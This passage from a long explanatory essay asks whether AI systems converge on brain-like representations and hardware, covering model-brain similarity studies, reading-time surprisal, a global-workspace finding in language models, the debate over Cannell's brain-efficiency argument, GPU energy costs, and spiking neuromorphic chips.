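The likely reason is that the most accurate models recognise objects differently from primates. Linsley and colleagues built an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object in it. They compared these marks with the pixels that most influenced each model. Agreement rose with accuracy at first, then dropped sharply as models started to rely on background textures and even on text labels within the picture. Text such as a watermark can help identify what a stock photograph contains, but monkeys did not evolve to use it.

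The two studies disagree even though they took most of their vision models from the same public library. This may be partly because they used different brains and different measures. A single correlation can also hide a change in the trend among the most accurate models. Suppose five models have accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and similarity scores of 0.30, 0.38, 0.46, 0.50 and 0.47. The correlation is about 0.9, even though the most accurate model is less brain-like than the second most accurate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Alignment between Brains and AI* reports that similarity kept rising as accuracy approached its limit.

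Linsley and colleagues have the stronger evidence about the most capable AI systems. They looked specifically for a change in the trend, used recordings of neurons rather than a scanner's slow, indirect signal, and found a similar reversal in people's judgements about pictures.

They also restored some of the similarity by training models to use the same parts of a picture that people had marked. These models predicted the monkeys' neurons better. Training them this way required extra human data. Ordinary training seems to produce some resemblance to the brain without anyone aiming for it, but beyond a certain level of accuracy, developers have to pursue further resemblance deliberately.

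### Language models and the language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared eight Pythia models, with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, to five sets of recordings from the brain's language network at 34 points in training. For roughly the first 128 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), similarity stayed near the level of an untrained model. It then climbed steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and levelled off for the rest of the 300 billion. Larger models were not reliably more brain-like when the researchers compared the same number of units from each.

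This agrees quite well with the results of *Alignment between Brains and AI* for the same family of models, where similarity also rises early and then levels off. The two studies differ mainly in interpretation. One describes brain-likeness as a step towards ability, while the other describes models that "outgrow" the language network.

The early rise in similarity coincided with the models learning grammar. Their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving after similarity levelled off. These later improvements may not have made the models more brain-like, but the plateau could also reflect the language network's narrow function. People with damage confined to their language areas can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic and solve problems. A model learning to reason could therefore be growing more like another part of the brain, which these recordings would miss. AlKhamissi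 and colleagues leave this question open.

All these models are also small by current standards. Outside researchers need access to a model's internal activity to compute a score, so they mostly study models whose weights are public. The trend may turn upwards again in the most advanced systems, but there is no good evidence that it does.

### Reading times

Models can also be compared with people from the outside, at the level of function. Readers slow down at words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a language model by its surprisal,

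surprisal = −log₂(probability the model gave to the word)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a model predicts words as people do, its surprisal should be high where people read slowly.

Early studies found that better language models predicted reading times better, as *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) recounts. Later, Oh and Schuler's *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) examined 13 models from two families and found the reverse, that the better a model was at predicting text, the worse it was at predicting how long people spent on each word.

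Names were one cause of the poorer fit, because large models seem to memorise sequences from their training data and so can predict surnames that make an ordinary reader pause. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models of current design fit human reading times best after about 2 billion training tokens, and less well with further training. The 2026 paper finds the best fit in models that behave like n-gram models, a much older and simpler technology that predicts each word from only the few before it.

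This is what we should expect if people and models face the same task but have different limits. Nobody has read billions of words or can recall them exactly. A model that has read that much and can recall it will predict text better than a person can, and to that extent it will imitate a person less well. A shared task makes designs converge only while they are under similar constraints.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

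In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader form of convergence. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that as AI models improve, their internal representations approach a single statistical model of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's image of people who see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a cat and the sentence "a cat is sleeping" are two shadows of the same cat, so a vision model and a language model should come to represent the cat in similar ways. Brains learn about the same world, so the hypothesis suggests that they should form similar representations too.

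Huh and colleagues tested this with images and their captions. They checked whether items that were close neighbours in a vision model were also close neighbours in a language model. Agreement was higher for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which is far from a shared model of the world.

The trend could also be partly an artefact. Some similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when their representations have become no more alike. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the items, which removes any real correspondence, and measuring the score that remains. Such checks matter because some untrained models beat trained ones on CKA. The choice of test material is another problem. People write captions to describe what is in a picture, so agreement on captioned photographs doesn't show that the models would agree on things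 that only one kind of data captures, such as the exact texture of a carpet or the plot of a novel.

Vision models are the main counterexample for brains, because their similarity to brains has declined. Linsley and colleagues cite the hypothesis to support the idea that an ordinary network might still learn the brain's strategies with the right data and goal. That may be true, but if every failure to converge can be blamed on the wrong data, the hypothesis no longer predicts much about the models that companies actually build.

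### A global workspace in language models

The most striking recent claim of convergence is about how a model organises its thinking rather than how it represents sentences or pictures. It involves global workspace theory, an influential account of why people are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. The theory holds that many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A few items at a time enter a shared workspace, where many other processes can use them. These are the items a person can describe, keep in mind and reason about.

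*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that models made by the AI company Anthropic have something similar to a global workspace. The paper introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For every word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later, averaged over 1,000 different texts. Researchers can then look for these patterns to see which words a model has ready. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

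The team picked out these representations because the model could put them into words. It then tested for four other properties that the theory associates with conscious access, and found evidence for each:

- The model can bring a concept to mind when instructed to.
- It uses these representations for reasoning in several steps.
- It can apply the same content to different tasks.
- They make up only a small part of its internal activity.

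When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

Nobody designed the models to have such a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that brains and models could both have developed one because a common format lets one part of the system write down an intermediate result once for many other parts to read. This would be real convergence, although engineers provided some of the means. Every transformer has a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds to, but engineers didn't specify that a small set of representations should have special access to it.

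The resemblance is more in function than in mechanism. According to the theory, the brain's workspace depends on activity that circulates in loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each new token. The models also have no clearly separate specialised processors, and it is uncertain whether they have anything like "ignition", the sudden process by which items are thought to enter the brain's workspace. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge all these differences and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

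Anthropic invited comments on the paper from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is valuable, but it isn't a replication by another laboratory. The team also looked for features that one theory of the brain describes, and researchers who started from a rival theory might have noticed different ones.

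### Are AI's repeated inventions independent?

Convergence could also show up in the designs themselves. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* lists 14 repeated inventions, but its author, Theodor Spiro, accepts that contact between research groups may have inflated his counts, and he treats them as "upper bounds".

He also gives a stricter count, which includes only inventions that share no authors and come from different areas of application. Attention, gating and normalisation (rescaling a network's activity to keep it in a stable range) each drop from five inventions to four. This is still not strict enough, because a researcher could read about attention in another team's machine translation work and add it to a vision model. That would count as a separate invention, even though the researcher copied the idea. Inventions are independent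 only if the second group didn't know about the first group's work. Dates and citations could help establish that, though people don't always cite what influenced them.

If later groups took the attention mechanism from the first group, their adoption of it still shows that it was useful for more than translation, but not that researchers would have arrived at it if the first group had never published.

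Spiro's main result compares how AI systems and organisms respond to changes. He collected 935 experiments in which researchers removed or altered part of an AI system. Removing a whole component made performance worse in 68% of cases, made little difference in 19% and improved it in 13%. He finds that the distribution of these effects has a similar shape to that of mutation effects in fruit flies and yeast. Even if this is correct, it shows that AI designs and organisms respond to change in similar ways, not that the designs are becoming more like organisms. Spiro reconstructed most of the biological data from published summaries, and he concedes that removing parts from an airliner might give a similar pattern.

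### Do models resemble brains because they learn from people?

Some of language models' human-like habits almost certainly come from the text they learned from. Spiro describes a companion study in which three leading language models made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors were closely correlated, and they misjudged much the same topics that people had misjudged before ChatGPT existed. It is simpler to explain these shared errors as inherited from training data than as the result of people and models facing the same demands. The vision models that became more brain-like after learning from people's marks on pictures also show that human data can create a resemblance.

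But human data can't explain all of the similarity between models and brains. Untrained models have seen no human data, yet they score about half as high on brain similarity as trained ones. Temporal-difference learning matched the dopamine signal without learning from human writing. Vision models predict the activity of neurons in monkeys, even though people took and labelled the training photographs. Human choices may still matter in this case, because people decided what to photograph.

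As models learned from more human text and pictures, their similarity to the brain levelled off in language and fell in vision. If imitation were the main cause of the similarity, we might expect it to have kept rising. This counts against the simplest version of the imitation theory, but equally against the idea that the demands of a task always push AI towards the brain's solution.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) finds that language models do equally well on scientific text that runs forwards and backwards. No human reader could match that, so the models' skill seems to come from a general ability to learn patterns, not just those of human language. The paper also notes that prediction is central both to how people process language and to how these models learn. This shared goal could give brains and language models some features in common, even though they otherwise work quite differently.

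The similarity probably has several causes: network designs that combine information from context, the shared goal of prediction, and training on human data. Existing studies can't show how much each contributes, because nearly all the trained models in them learned from material that people had made or selected. If developers rely more on data from simulations, experiments and the models' own attempts at problems, the resemblance that comes from human data should fade, leaving the part that comes from demands that brains and models share.

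## Does the cost of energy force AI toward brain-like hardware?

Training alone can't make hardware more brain-like, but Jacob Cannell argues that the cost of energy eventually will. His essay *Brain Efficiency*, published on the forum LessWrong, tries to show from physics that the brain is close to the best that a practical computer can do. If so, economically efficient AI will have to resemble the brain.

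### Cannell's argument

His reasoning has five steps:

1. Every computer spends energy on changing and sending bits, and physics sets a minimum.
2. The brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical minimum for a machine of its size.
3. A GPU running a network as large as the brain spends far more, mostly on moving weights from memory to the circuits that use them.
4. GPUs are approaching limits of their own, so better manufacturing won't close the gap.
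5. Companies compete on cost, so they will end up with hardware that keeps weights where it uses them, as the brain does, and with brain-like circuits and training to match.

For the second step, Cannell estimates that a machine with the brain's wiring would need up to 1 watt to send its signals reliably. The synapses, the connections between neurons, would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual power use at about 10 watts, though most estimates are nearer 20.

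For the third, he imagines a network with 10¹⁵ bits of weights stored 3 centimetres from the arithmetic circuits. By his figures, reading all the weights once takes about 3,000 joules, so reading them 100 times a second takes 300,000 watts. The brain leaves its weights in place and sends only the neurons' signals, which are about 10,000 times fewer than the weights. He concludes that the future of AGI "is to become more like the brain, not less".

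### The Landauer limit

The minimum in the first step comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked it out in 1961. Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0 without keeping any record of what it was. Two possible states, 0 and 1, have become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to make up for the loss by absorbing heat. The smallest amount of heat is

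E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) expresses the same limit as 3.48 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule.

Today's chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit of information. One arithmetic operation on Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, takes about 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). At the limit, that would be enough to erase roughly 180 million bits, far more than an operation on two 16-bit numbers needs to erase. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits of this kind as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

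### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A chip sends a bit along a wire by changing the wire's voltage, which takes more charge, and so more energy, when the wire is longer. The circuits that multiply two numbers are tiny, so their wires are short, but data from main memory has to travel from separate chips. According to *TokenJoule* (2026), a modern GPU uses about three times as much energy to fetch data from this off-chip memory as from the cache its processor cores share, and eight times as much as from the small memory beside each core.

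An H100 GPU takes about 180 times as much energy to fetch a 16-bit weight from its main memory as to compute with it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 11.68 picojoules for each bit fetched, so fetching the weight takes 16 × 11.68 = 186.88 picojoules. The GPU then uses the weight for one multiplication and one addition, which together take 2 × 0.52 = 1.04 picojoules.

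But a GPU can use a weight many times once it has fetched it. Companies that run language models group requests into batches, and the GPU works out the next token for every user in the batch at the same time. All of them need the same weights. If B is the number of users in the batch, then

energy per operation = arithmetic cost + (fetch cost ÷ B)

where an operation is one multiplication plus one addition. With the H100 figures, in picojoules:

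| Users in the batch | Arithmetic | Share of the fetch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 186.88 | 187.92 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.87 | 2.91 |

Batching cuts the energy per operation by a factor of about 65, which removes most of the reason to copy the brain. Hardware that never had to fetch a weight could in principle cut energy use by a factor of 180 with one user, but with 100 users it could cut it by only a factor of 2.8, if its arithmetic were as efficient as the GPU's.

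Long conversations offset some of the energy that batching saves. A language model stores notes on each user's conversation, which the GPU has to read for every new token and which users can't share. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (Niu, Sencer and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for energy per token that includes reading both the weights and the notes. In tests with three models on two generations of Nvidia GPUs, the formula's predictions for new workloads were within 4% of the measured energy. Suppose a model's weights take up 14 gigabytes and its notes take up 0.1 megabytes per token. With 100 users sharing each read of the weights, each new token accounts for only 0.14 gigabytes of them. But for a user 10,000 tokens into a conversation, the GPU also has to read 1 gigabyte of notes for each new token.

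The problem is also getting harder for chip designers. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the rate at which they could read memory rose only 17-fold. It notes that two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid off-chip memory by filling very large chips with fast memory. This brings memory closer to computation, as in a brain, but the chips still run ordinary neural networks.

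Cannell estimates that about 1,000 GPUs sharing weights could hold one brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it at once, using around 1 kilowatt per copy. That is about 100 times his figure for the brain, but far less than 300,000 watts. In discussion with his critics, he objected that all 1,000 copies would be the same mind, whereas brain-like hardware could run 1,000 different ones.

This matters if AI systems come to learn separately from each user's experience, because users whose weights were all different could not share weight fetches in a batch. Giving each user a small set of private weights and sharing the rest would take less energy. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) mentions ways of adapting a model that train 1% of its weights or fewer. If each of the 100 users had private versions of 1% of the weights, fetching them would add 1.87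 picojoules per operation, for a total of about 4.8 picojoules, which is still only a fortieth of the energy needed with a single user.

### Is the brain close to a physical limit?

Critics have objected most to the second step, particularly Cannell's model of wires. He divides a wire into "tiles" about a nanometre long and assumes that moving a bit from one tile to the next requires a minimum amount of energy. A millimetre contains a million tiles, which gives a minimum of 10 to 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit per millimetre, depending on how reliable the signal has to be. Wires in real chips use about that much, and Cannell takes the match as support for his model.

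A critic writing as DaemonicSigil replies in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that Landauer's limit applies to erasing a bit, not moving one. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil also disputes Cannell's figure for synapses, which is based on the energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers with noisy analogue signals. The thermodynamic minimum for doing this digitally is nearly 20,000 times lower.

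Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, offers a different explanation for why real chips match Cannell's figure. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and designers use the same voltage on the wires because that is easiest. Sending a signal along a wire would take only about 0.7 millivolts. Since energy rises with the square of the voltage, chips use roughly 500,000 times the energy the wires require. Closing that gap would take billions of microscopic voltage converters or a new kind of switch. Byrnes believes that physics allows this, but he doesn't expect it in commercial chips soon.

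Another critic gave a counterexample based on the published specifications of a thick coaxial cable. When one watt of signal enters 100 metres of the cable, 0.906 watts turns into heat. The cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. Cannell answered that the tiles should be longer in thicker wires, and that his model then gives the right result. But if the tile length has to change to suit the wire, the model is more of a rule of thumb than a law of physics.

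A prize contest for checking the essay ended in July 2023. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and a third critic, Ege Erdil, each won $150. The organiser, who described his own assessment as a layman's, had started out very sympathetic to Cannell but came to think the tile model "likely invalid". Cannell maintains that he meant only conventional computers, which dissipate the energy in each bit when they erase it, and has agreed to say so more carefully.

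Other estimates of the brain's distance from the Landauer limit vary enormously. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's power use for computing and communication at only 1.26 times the limit. It assumes that the brain does 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and erases 128 bits for each, which is very generous to the brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the gap at a factor of about a million, although it warns that its figures aren't strictly comparable. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the limit. He pointed out that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

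The critics have the stronger case. If ordinary engineering difficulties, not thermodynamics, keep chips from using less energy, engineers may find a solution that no animal has used. The energy used to move data is still a real problem, because the H100 figures don't depend on the tile model. It gives designers a reason to keep memory close to computation, but not to copy anything else about the brain. One reader of Cannell's essay thought that calling a chip brain-like because it combined memory and processing would be like calling a fighter jet a sparrow because both have wings. He imagined such a chip running standard AI software and predicted that programmers would barely notice the change.

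### Does the most efficient design win?

Companies might not care about energy efficiency, even if the brain were the most efficient computer possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, told Cannell that it is irrelevant to predicting the future of AGI. His impression was that electricity makes up less than a tenth of the cost of computing. Developers will therefore accept a design that wastes energy if it is smarter, faster or available sooner.

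The electricity bills are easy to work out. A system that runs all year uses its power in kilowatts multiplied by 8,760 hours. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour:

| System | Power | Electricity in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as a brain | 20 watts | 175 kWh | $18 |
| Cannell's estimate for GPUs | 1 kilowatt | 8,760 kWh | $876 |
| 1,000 times the power of a brain | 20 kilowatts | 175,200 kWh | $17,520 |

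Replacing the 1-kilowatt system with a 20-watt one would save $858 a year. Cannell thought that renting enough business-grade GPUs for one such system might cost $20,000 a year, so brain-like hardware that cost even 5% more overall would cancel the saving. If the system could do the work of a skilled employee, the whole electricity bill would be tiny compared with the salary. A comment in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* makes a similar point about a server that uses 1,000 times as much power as the brain, and says that no other conclusion depends on the technical argument over energy.

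Other critics compare birds with aeroplanes. A bird flies a long way on few calories, but jet fuel is cheap, and passengers would rather reach London quickly than save energy. Olin-Ammentorp uses the same comparison to argue that an efficient biological design can survive in a niche that the dominant machine doesn't serve. Aeroplanes carry hundreds of people across the Pacific, but until drones arrived they couldn't deliver one small parcel to one address, something carrier pigeons had done for centuries.

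Cannell conceded much of this. He expects the first AGI to run on GPUs and brain-like hardware to take over later, when manufacturers can no longer make conventional chips more efficient. Kokotajlo said he wouldn't have objected if the essay had put it that way. This leaves a weaker forecast, in which energy influences the hardware that comes after the first very capable AI systems. By then those systems might be designing the chips, and they would have no particular reason to choose a brain-like design if another worked better.

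### Brains and machines at the same work

Comparing watts alone makes brains look more efficient than they are, because a GPU that draws hundreds of watts may be serving dozens of people at once. Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy used per token of language. People speak about 100 to 300 words a minute, and a word is about two tokens, so a 20-watt brain uses about 2 to 6 joules per token. He finds that language models running on the Nvidia A10, an older and fairly ordinary GPU, can use a similar amount or less.

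This is weaker evidence than it seems. To qualify for the comparison, a model only had to score as well as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. The comparison also measures energy per token rather than energy per correctly completed task. Suppose a person solves a problem in 10 minutes, during which the brain uses 12,000 joules. A model that uses 1 joule per token would use less energy than the brain if it solved the problem in 1,000 tokens, but more if it needed 20,000.

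Olin-Ammentorp also compares single operations, estimating that a brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per joule. He bases this on the brain's power, its number of synapses and an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second. (The paper gives the number of synapses as 500 billion, but the result requires about 500 trillion.) Most AI chips do worse, some by several orders of magnitude, but chips that use very low-precision numbers are catching up. *Any-Rate* (2026) uses a figure of 88 trillion operations per joule for a specialised chip, excluding the energy needed to fetch data from outside the chip.

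However, a synaptic operation isn't equivalent to an arithmetic operation. A commenter on the prize announcement observed that a person multiplying decimals by hand manages less than one calculation every two minutes, so almost any chip is far more efficient than a brain at that task. Communication also still takes energy when memory and computation are kept together. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) cites analyses showing that communication between neurons uses most of the brain's energy.

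The brain has a clearer advantage in learning. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) emphasise that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime using orders of magnitude less energy than AI. A 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took around 10²⁵ operations. At the H100's 0.52 picojoules per operation, the arithmetic alone would take 1.4 million kilowatt-hours, about 275 times as much as the brain uses. But a developer can copy the trained model, and divided among a million users, the training energy comes to 1.4 kilowatt-hours each. That saving would be lost with what Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, in which what the hardware learns can't be separated from the device.

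Olin-Ammentorp concludes that biology has most to offer outside data centres. A data centre can fill its batches because people in many places have already turned their problems into text. A robot receives large amounts of raw sensory data in one place and has to act on it immediately. No other users share its weights, and the same is true of a personal device. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that a device running a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights for one user would use 2.24 joules per token to fetch the weights. That alone would drain a phone battery holding 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 joules, after about 24,000 tokens.

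Even here, brain-like hardware competes with chips that copy nothing from the brain. *Any-Rate* describes reading fewer bits per weight as the main way to save energy when a chip serves one user. If engineers stored the same 7 billion weights in 4 bits each, and used memory that needed 3.7 picojoules per bit (the paper's figure) instead of 20, fetching them would take about 0.1 joules per token. The battery would then last for about 500,000 tokens.

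### When electricity is scarce

All this assumes that an operator can buy as much electricity as it wants. If it can't, saving power becomes worth far more than the money saved on electricity. For example, a data centre limited to 100 megawatts by its grid connection, and earning $20,000 a year from each kilowatt of computing, would take in $2 billion a year and spend $88 million on electricity. Hardware that did the same work with half the power would save the owner $44 million a year at the same output, but using the spare power to run twice as many systems would bring in another $2 billion, less the cost of the extra machines. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) names tokens per second per megawatt as a key measure for AI service providers.

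Kokotajlo's reply is weaker in these conditions, because electricity can be a small part of the cost and still limit how much AI a company can run. Demand has grown fast enough to strain supplies. Niu and colleagues cite Google's report that its products processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, compared with about 480 trillion a year earlier. To keep its energy use flat, Google would have had to cut the energy per token by 85%. But memory was also in short supply. Its price surged in 2026, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, and a machine that stored separate weights for every user would need more memory than one that shared them.

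When power is scarce, AI developers benefit from any way of getting more work from a megawatt, and brain-like chips are only one option. Vartziotis and colleagues list smaller models, shorter answers, compressed notes and better batching, all of which work on existing GPUs. Developers can also look for more power. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant once its owner had restarted it, and Elon Musk's xAI installed gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. No large AI developer is known to have moved its main models to neuromorphic chips because of a shortage of electricity. That would make sense only if the chips did more useful work per megawatt than the latest GPUs running full batches.

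## How do brain-like chips compare with ordinary ones?

Neuromorphic chips use less energy than GPUs on some tasks, mostly when they handle one input at a time and most of the network is inactive. The advantage shrinks, and sometimes reverses, against an ordinary network that engineers have also optimised to save energy.

### How a spiking neuron works

The running total that makes a spiking neuron fire usually leaks away over time. Engineers call this the leaky integrate-and-fire model, and they call the total the membrane potential, after the voltage across a nerve cell's outer membrane. Li, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Dual-axis attribution of zebrafish tectal microcircuits for energy-efficient and robust neuro-computing*, give the standard equation:

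τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V is the membrane potential, V_rest is the level it leaks back to, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how slowly the potential leaks.

Digital chips work in time steps. If V_rest is 0, the equation becomes

V(t) = λV(t − 1) + x(t)

where λ is the fraction of the potential that survives from one step to the next, and x(t) is the sum of the weights on connections where a spike has just arrived. Suppose λ is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and the neuron has one input with a weight of 0.8.

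| Step | Does a spike arrive? | Membrane potential | Does the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | No |
| 2 | No | 0.4 | No |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | No |
| 4 | Yes | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | No |
| 5 | Yes | 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.25 | Yes, then resets to 0 |
| 6 | No | 0 | No |

The spikes at steps 1 and 4 were too far apart to make the neuron fire, but the spikes at steps 4 and 5 were close enough. A unit in an ordinary network doesn't retain earlier inputs in this way.

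A spike is either there or not, so the chip only has to add the weight to the total, which takes less energy than multiplying. If no spike arrives, it can skip the weight.

### Why energy falls only when spikes are rare

A spiking network needs several time steps to send what an ordinary network sends as one number. If only the number of spikes matters, a neuron with 5 time steps can send any whole number from 0 to 5. An ordinary chip can store that number in 3 bits and send it once.

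Suppose a unit has 100 inputs. In the ordinary network, 80 of them are zero, so a chip that skips zeros uses 20 weights. In the spiking network, the chip uses a weight every time a spike arrives:

weight uses = inputs × time steps × spike rate

The spike rate is the share of time steps in which an average input fires. With 5 time steps and a spike rate of 10%, the chip uses weights 50 times, which is worse than the ordinary network's 20. At a spike rate of 4%, the chip also uses them 20 times.

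*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller calculation that includes arithmetic, memory and the messages between a chip's cores. It compares each spiking network with an ordinary one of the same structure and matching precision. With 5 time steps, the spiking network used less energy only if its spike rate was below about 5.7%. A spiking version of the network in the example couldn't go far below that, because every input that isn't zero needs at least one spike, which makes its minimum rate 4%. Yan and colleagues take 4 time steps and a spike rate of 10% as typical of well-known spiking networks, and 32 steps and 20% as typical of those built for high accuracy.

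Part of the problem is that each spike message has to carry an address, because the receiving core can't predict which neuron will fire. The calculation assumes 3 picojoules per bit for these irregular messages and 0.25 for a steady stream of ordinary data.

The researchers also ran both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. These are their results for VGG16, a convolutional network:

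| Time steps | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, spiking | Spiking energy ÷ ordinary energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 91.8% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 2.24 |

The spiking network matches the ordinary one in accuracy but uses more than twice the energy when both run at their most accurate settings. The accuracies and spike rates come from running the networks, but the energy figures come from a formula, so a real chip could use more or less energy.

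Batching, which lets a network use each fetched weight several times, makes it even harder for spiking networks to compete. In one typical case, when both networks used each fetched weight once, the spiking network did better only if its messages travelled less than about 0.46 steps between neighbouring cores on average. When both used each weight 64 times, that limit fell to 0.05, so spikes could hardly ever leave their own core. Batching had removed most of the overhead of fetching weights, leaving the overhead of sending messages, where spiking networks do worst.

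Many published comparisons are more favourable to spiking networks than this. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) points out that researchers often compare them with ordinary networks that nobody has optimised to save energy. Other comparisons count operations but leave out memory access. *STEP* (2025) found that a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for arithmetic than an ordinary low-precision transformer, but more in total once memory access was included. Li and colleagues estimate energy by counting spikes, which is reasonable for finding parts of a simulated zebrafish circuit that contribute a lot for little activity. But the count can't be converted into watts without knowing what else the chip has to do.

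### Why spikes are hard to train through

Backpropagation needs small changes in the weights to affect the error, but with a spiking neuron they usually make no difference. At step 4 in the first table, the potential was 0.9. If the weight had been 0.81 instead of 0.8, the potential would have been about 0.91, which is still below the threshold, so the neuron would have sent nothing. As *Learning Spiking Neural Network from Easy to Hard task* (2023) explains, the slope of the neuron's output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. The training program can't use either value to work out how to adjust the weight.

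Surrogate gradients get round this with a deliberate inconsistency. The program runs the network forwards with real spikes, but when it works backwards it pretends that each neuron's output rises smoothly as its potential approaches the threshold. One common choice is the slope of an S-shaped curve:

surrogate slope = kσ(1 − σ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(V − θ)))

Here θ is the threshold and k sets how steep the curve is. If θ is 1 and k is 5, a neuron with a potential of 0.9 has a slope of about 1.2, and one with a potential of 0.2 has a slope of about 0.09. Training therefore concentrates on neurons whose potential is close to the threshold.

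*Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) notes that although this method lets the error pass back to earlier layers, a weight still changes only if there is spiking activity. The sparse activity that saves energy therefore also gives the network less to learn from.

The theory is incomplete too. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) shows that the method has a sound basis for neurons that fire at random, with a probability that depends on their potential. But although surrogate gradients work well in practice, they are generally not the true slope of any single error measure, so following them is not guaranteed to reduce the error.

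Training spiking networks with surrogate gradients also makes them less brain-like. Their signals resemble a brain's, but they learn through a form of backpropagation, usually run on GPUs.

### The main chips and cameras

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 small cores, each with its own memory. The cores send messages only when they have something to send. The largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, contains 1,152 of these chips and can hold about 1 billion neurons and 128 billion connections. Intel announced in 2024 that it had installed the machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and reported an efficiency of more than 15 trillion operations per joule. An H100 GPU performs about 2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, based on a figure of 0.52 picojoules per operation.

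But Intel's result came from a test network fed with random noise. Engineers had removed 90% of its connections, and only about 10% of its neurons were active at a time. The network performed no task, so Intel had no accuracy to report. The test shows that Hala Point can take advantage of sparse activity, but it doesn't show that useful networks are this sparse.

IBM's NorthPole, which doesn't use spikes, has the strongest results on a standard task. It is a digital chip that keeps all of a network's weights in memory spread among its 256 cores and does ordinary arithmetic on numbers of 8 bits or fewer. IBM reported in 2023 that NorthPole processed about 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100 GPU when running ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. IBM chose the V100, which dates from 2017, because the two chips use similar manufacturing technology. That makes it a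 fair comparison of designs, but it doesn't show how NorthPole compares with the H100, a newer GPU that buyers could already get in 2023.

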